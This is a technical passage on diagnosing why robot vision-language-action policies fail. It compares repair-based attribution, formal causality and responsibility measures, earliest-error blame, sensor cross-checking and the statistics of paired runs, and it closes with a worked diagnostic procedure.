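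Those targets are also averages over ten tasks and many starting positions, so they can't show whether an estimate is right for a particular episode. The evidence on single episodes is indirect. In disturbed runs, the model gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success about 92% of the time. A lookup table of average failure rates for each combination did so 86% of the time. In undisturbed runs, the model was at chance on the first image and reached 72% on the last. The model therefore adds some information about the individual run, but it can't predict from the first image which undisturbed runs will fail.

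In the tests on a real arm, the model's estimates were close to the measured benefits of removing each disturbance:

| Disturbance | Measured benefit | Model's estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

This agreement is limited evidence because the measured benefits include the episodes on which the team trained the model, and because the fog and blur were digital effects added to the camera images. In one demonstration, the model's predicted risk tracked disturbances as they changed during a run. The risk approached 1 in near-darkness and fell after someone restored the light, and the robot then finished the task.

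The method works only for types of disturbance that the team labelled in the training data. A related test can flag when an image contains something new, but it can't estimate how much removing the new element would help.

The method also covers only visual faults. The risk model receives no proprioception, and its definition of the scene includes the instruction, so it treats the instruction as correct. One search in October 2026 found no extension to language or proprioception. The definition of $\Delta$ would carry over easily, but detecting the faults would be harder. "Put the yellow cup on the plate" is a normal instruction, and nothing in the text or image shows that the operator meant the white one. A joint reading that is two degrees off also looks normal until someone compares it with another measurement.

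### Two faults, each enough

Attribution by repair is misleading when a failure is overdetermined. Suppose the robot always fails in the dark, and also always fails when the operator types "yellow" but means "white". In a run with both faults, repairing only one doesn't prevent the failure, so each fault scores zero, even though repairing both would have prevented it.

OpenVLA's runs with bad lighting and a shifted camera came close to this. The estimated benefits of repairing each problem alone add up to only 0.23, compared with 0.86 for repairing both together.

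The gap between the joint benefit and the sum of the single benefits is

$$\Delta_{\{j,k\}} - \Delta_j - \Delta_k = r(j) + r(k) - r(j,k) - r(\emptyset)$$

where $r(j)$ is the failure rate with only fault $j$, $r(j,k)$ the rate with both, and $r(\emptyset)$ the rate with neither. The gap is large when each fault does serious damage alone. For π0.5, which was sensitive mainly to blur, the single benefits mostly added up to about the joint benefit.

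The opposite error occurs when a failure requires both faults, because each fault then gets full credit for the failure. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) has an example that covers both cases. Lightning ($L$) strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match ($M$). If either is enough to start a fire ($F$), then $F = \max(L, M)$. If the wood is so wet that both are needed, then $F = \min(L, M)$.

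### Causes that pass no simple test

In law, a cause passes the but-for test if the effect would not have happened without it. If the lightning and the match could each have started the fire alone, neither passes. The two faults in the dark room don't pass for the same reason, yet it would be odd to say that the failure had no cause.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a situation in which some of the other facts are different. They describe the situation with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on the others. For the robot, let $D = 1$ if the room is dark, $W = 1$ if the instruction has the wrong word, and $F = 1$ if the run fails:

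$$F = \max(D, W)$$

In the actual run, $D = W = 1$. If the instruction had been correct ($W = 0$), the robot would have failed in a dark room and succeeded in a bright one, so darkness counts as a cause. The same reasoning with a bright room makes the wrong word a cause too.

Allowing every contingency would identify too many causes. Suppose that in the dark the gripper knocks both cups off the table before it can pick one up. The wrong word would have caused a failure later, but the run never got that far. Let $K = 1$ if the cups fall and $Y = 1$ if the robot delivers the yellow cup:

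$$K = D \qquad Y = \min(W,\, 1-K) \qquad F = \max(K, Y)$$

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows only contingencies in which other variables keep their actual values. The robot didn't deliver the yellow cup, so $Y$ may be held at 0. If the room had been bright with $Y$ held at 0, $K$ and $F$ would both have been 0, so darkness is a cause. Correcting the word changes nothing while the cups are on the floor, so the wrong word isn't a cause.

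Darkness was the actual cause of this failure, but fixing the lighting alone would not have helped, because in a bright room the robot would have picked up the yellow cup and failed anyway. So the lamp isn't necessarily the first thing to fix. An engineer needs a record of events during the run, such as when the cups fell, to find the actual cause, but choosing a repair requires knowing what would have happened under different conditions.

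In the simpler model without $K$ and $Y$, darkness and the wrong word together form one cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, and each is part of that cause. This matches the repair results, since only repairing both prevents the failure.

These definitions depend on the chosen model. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. For a robot, the model also has to include time, because inputs affect actions and actions affect later inputs. Giving each image, sensor reading and action its own variable at each time step removes this circularity.

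### Sharing responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this all-or-nothing account into a score. If $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on a cause, then its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

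For the dark room and the wrong word, with $F = \max(D, W)$, one other fact has to change before the failure depends on either fault. Each therefore has a responsibility of 1/2. The table compares this with other scores when the robot always succeeds without faults:

| Situation | Repair benefit of each fault | Responsibility of each | Shapley share of each | Benefit of repairing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
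| Either fault is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The failure requires both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Responsibility distinguishes the two situations and is never zero for a real cause, but it doesn't measure how much a repair would help. If three faults are each sufficient to cause the failure, each has a responsibility of 1/3, although the robot would still fail after any two were repaired.

If the engineer doesn't know which model is right, Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over the possible models, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that either fault alone was enough and a 30% chance that only the wrong word mattered, darkness has an expected responsibility of $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and the wrong word has $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$.

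### Blaming the earliest error

A later error may only be a consequence of an earlier one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CanTest, a method for simulated agents that follow instructions to navigate buildings. CanTest divides an agent into perception, memory, planning and decision-making, and uses expert models to determine what each part should have produced.

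One method tests each error in a failed run by replacing the wrong output with the correct one at that time step and letting the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the error counts as failure-inducing. If there are several such errors, the earliest is treated as the cause of the failure.

The same approach could work for a robot's input streams by replacing a suspect input with the clean image, the true joint reading or the intended instruction. Suppose a blurred frame at step 40 makes the gripper knock over a cup. Correcting that frame would prevent the failure, but correcting an image at step 80 would be too late. The method would identify step 40, even if the inputs at step 80 look more unusual.

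The rule for choosing among several errors is partly a convention. If the wrist camera freezes at step 40 and the scene camera goes dark at step 80, the failure may require both faults. Correcting either would then save the run, but the rule attributes the failure only to the wrist camera. The method also corrects one error at a time, so if two errors are each enough to cause the failure, neither correction saves the run and the method identifies no cause.

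When Chen and colleagues replaced the blamed capability's outputs with the expected ones, between 81.3% and 96.7% of the failures became successes, depending on the agent and the capability. This supports their corrections, but it isn't an independent check of the attribution, because they had already chosen errors whose correction led to success. They acknowledge that the method relies on expert models and would be difficult to apply outside simulation.

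### Finding a faulty sensor by comparison

Redundancy makes it hard to tell which stream a policy relies on, but it helps locate a faulty sensor. Engineers have long found faults this way in aircraft and industrial plants. If two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three sensors, the faulty one is usually the one that disagrees with the other two.

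For example, the joint sensors might put the gripper 12 centimetres above the table, while separate estimates from the scene camera and a depth camera both put it at 20. The joint reading is then the likely fault. This reasoning assumes that only one measurement is wrong. If both cameras use the same bad calibration, a correct joint reading will look wrong.

If all three measurements agree and the robot still fails, the sensors are probably fine and the policy may be misusing a correct reading, as π0 did on the lower table. The instruction usually has no second measurement to check it against, so the engineer has to ask the operator what they meant.

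*Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned version of this comparison for a simulated arm that inserts a peg into a hole. The arm received colour images, depth images, force readings and proprioception. A network combined these into a shared representation and reconstructed each input from it. A corrupted input is hard to reconstruct, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. Because one bad input can also spoil the reconstruction of the others, the method flags the input whose error is furthest from its normal range.

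Once the method has found the faulty input, it drops that input and relies on the rest. To prepare for this, the team trained the network with one input missing at a time. With every sensor working, the arm succeeded in 96.7% of runs. The last two columns, calculated from the success rates, compare the effects of dropping and repairing the faulty input.

| Faulty input | Success with fault | Success after dropping the input | Gain from dropping | Gain from a full repair |
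|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 29.3% | 80.7% | 51.4 points | 67.4 points |
| Depth image | 0.7% | 82.0% | 81.3 points | 96.0 points |
| Force | 81.3% | 78.0% | −3.3 points | 15.4 points |

The method detected force faults almost as reliably as image faults, but force faults did much less harm. A fault can therefore be easy to detect without being the main reason for a failure. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policies may ignore force, but this is hard to reconcile with the 15-point loss, unless force readings normally contribute little to the shared representation but disturb it when corrupted.

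Dropping a faulty input can also make things worse. In another model the team tested, detection of bad images was nearly as good, but dropping the bad image lowered success from 50.0% to 8.7% because the policy couldn't use the remaining inputs.

Lee and colleagues assume that proprioception is always available, so the method never checks it for faults. They also corrupted only one input at a time. The method therefore can't show whether vision or proprioception is wrong when either might be.

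### How many runs are enough

Whether a repair helped is a statistical question, because the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of 50 runs before a repair and in 70% of 50 separate runs afterwards. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.096$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the improvement is 20 ± 19 points. The repair could have helped by as little as 1 point or as much as 39. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 177 runs in each condition.

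Paired runs can give a more precise answer for the same effort. In each pair, the robot starts from the same position with the same random seed, once with the repair and once without. A difficult starting position then affects both conditions equally. Only the pairs with different outcomes provide information about the repair. If $b$ is the share of pairs that the repair turns from failure to success, and $c$ the share that it turns from success to failure, the improvement is $b - c$, with a standard error of

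$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the repair saves 12 of 50 runs and spoils 2. Success still rises from 50% to 70%, but the interval is now 20 ± 14 points. If the outcomes within each pair were unrelated, the formula would give ±19 again, so pairing helps only to the extent that the two runs share the same difficulties. The runs start to differ once the repair changes an action, and on a physical robot only the starting conditions can be matched.

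Attributing a single failed episode starts with measuring how often the robot fails from the same starting position with nothing changed. If it fails half the time, one success after a repair means very little, and even five successes in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Testing more repairs increases the risk of a false positive. If five useless repairs each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

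### A diagnostic procedure

This procedure starts with the checks that take the least effort. In the example, the operator wanted a robot in a dim room to put the white cup on the plate, but it failed. The results are invented.

1. Repeat the run without changing anything. The robot fails in all 20 reruns from the same starting position, so the failure is not just bad luck.

2. Check every input against something independent of the policy. The operator rereads the instruction and notices that it says "yellow". The images are darker than any in the training data. A ruler confirms the gripper's height, so proprioception is probably correct.

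3. Repair all the known faults together, then each one separately. The robot succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with both repairs, 2 with only the instruction corrected and none with only the lamp on. Either fault is nearly enough to cause failure. But the robot normally succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, so there may be another problem.

4. If failures continue with correct inputs, test how the policy uses them. In most of the remaining failures, the robot takes the yellow cup from the left side of the table, where the white cup stood in most demonstrations. A conflict test like that of Fang and colleagues, repeated with the cups swapped, shows that the robot reaches left for "white" and right for "yellow" wherever the cups are. It has learned to associate each word with a place, so it needs demonstrations with the cups in more positions.

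5. If the problem could involve either vision or proprioception, change one while keeping the other fixed. This isn't necessary here. If the robot had always missed the cup by a few centimetres, the engineer could have shifted the state reading while leaving the images alone.

6. If a run starts well and then goes wrong, find out when. In a simulator, the engineer can restore the correct inputs from step 20 onwards, then from step 40, and so on. If restoring them from step 40 saves the run but restoring them from step 60 doesn't, the decisive damage happened in between.

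7. Calculate closed-loop Shapley values only if it is still unclear how the streams interact, since they can take thousands of simulated runs for one task.

8. Test the remedy on new starting positions, including some where the old policy succeeded. After retraining, the engineer runs the old and new policies in 50 matched pairs. The new policy succeeds in 14 runs that the old one failed and fails in 3 where the old one succeeded, an improvement of 22 ± 15 points.
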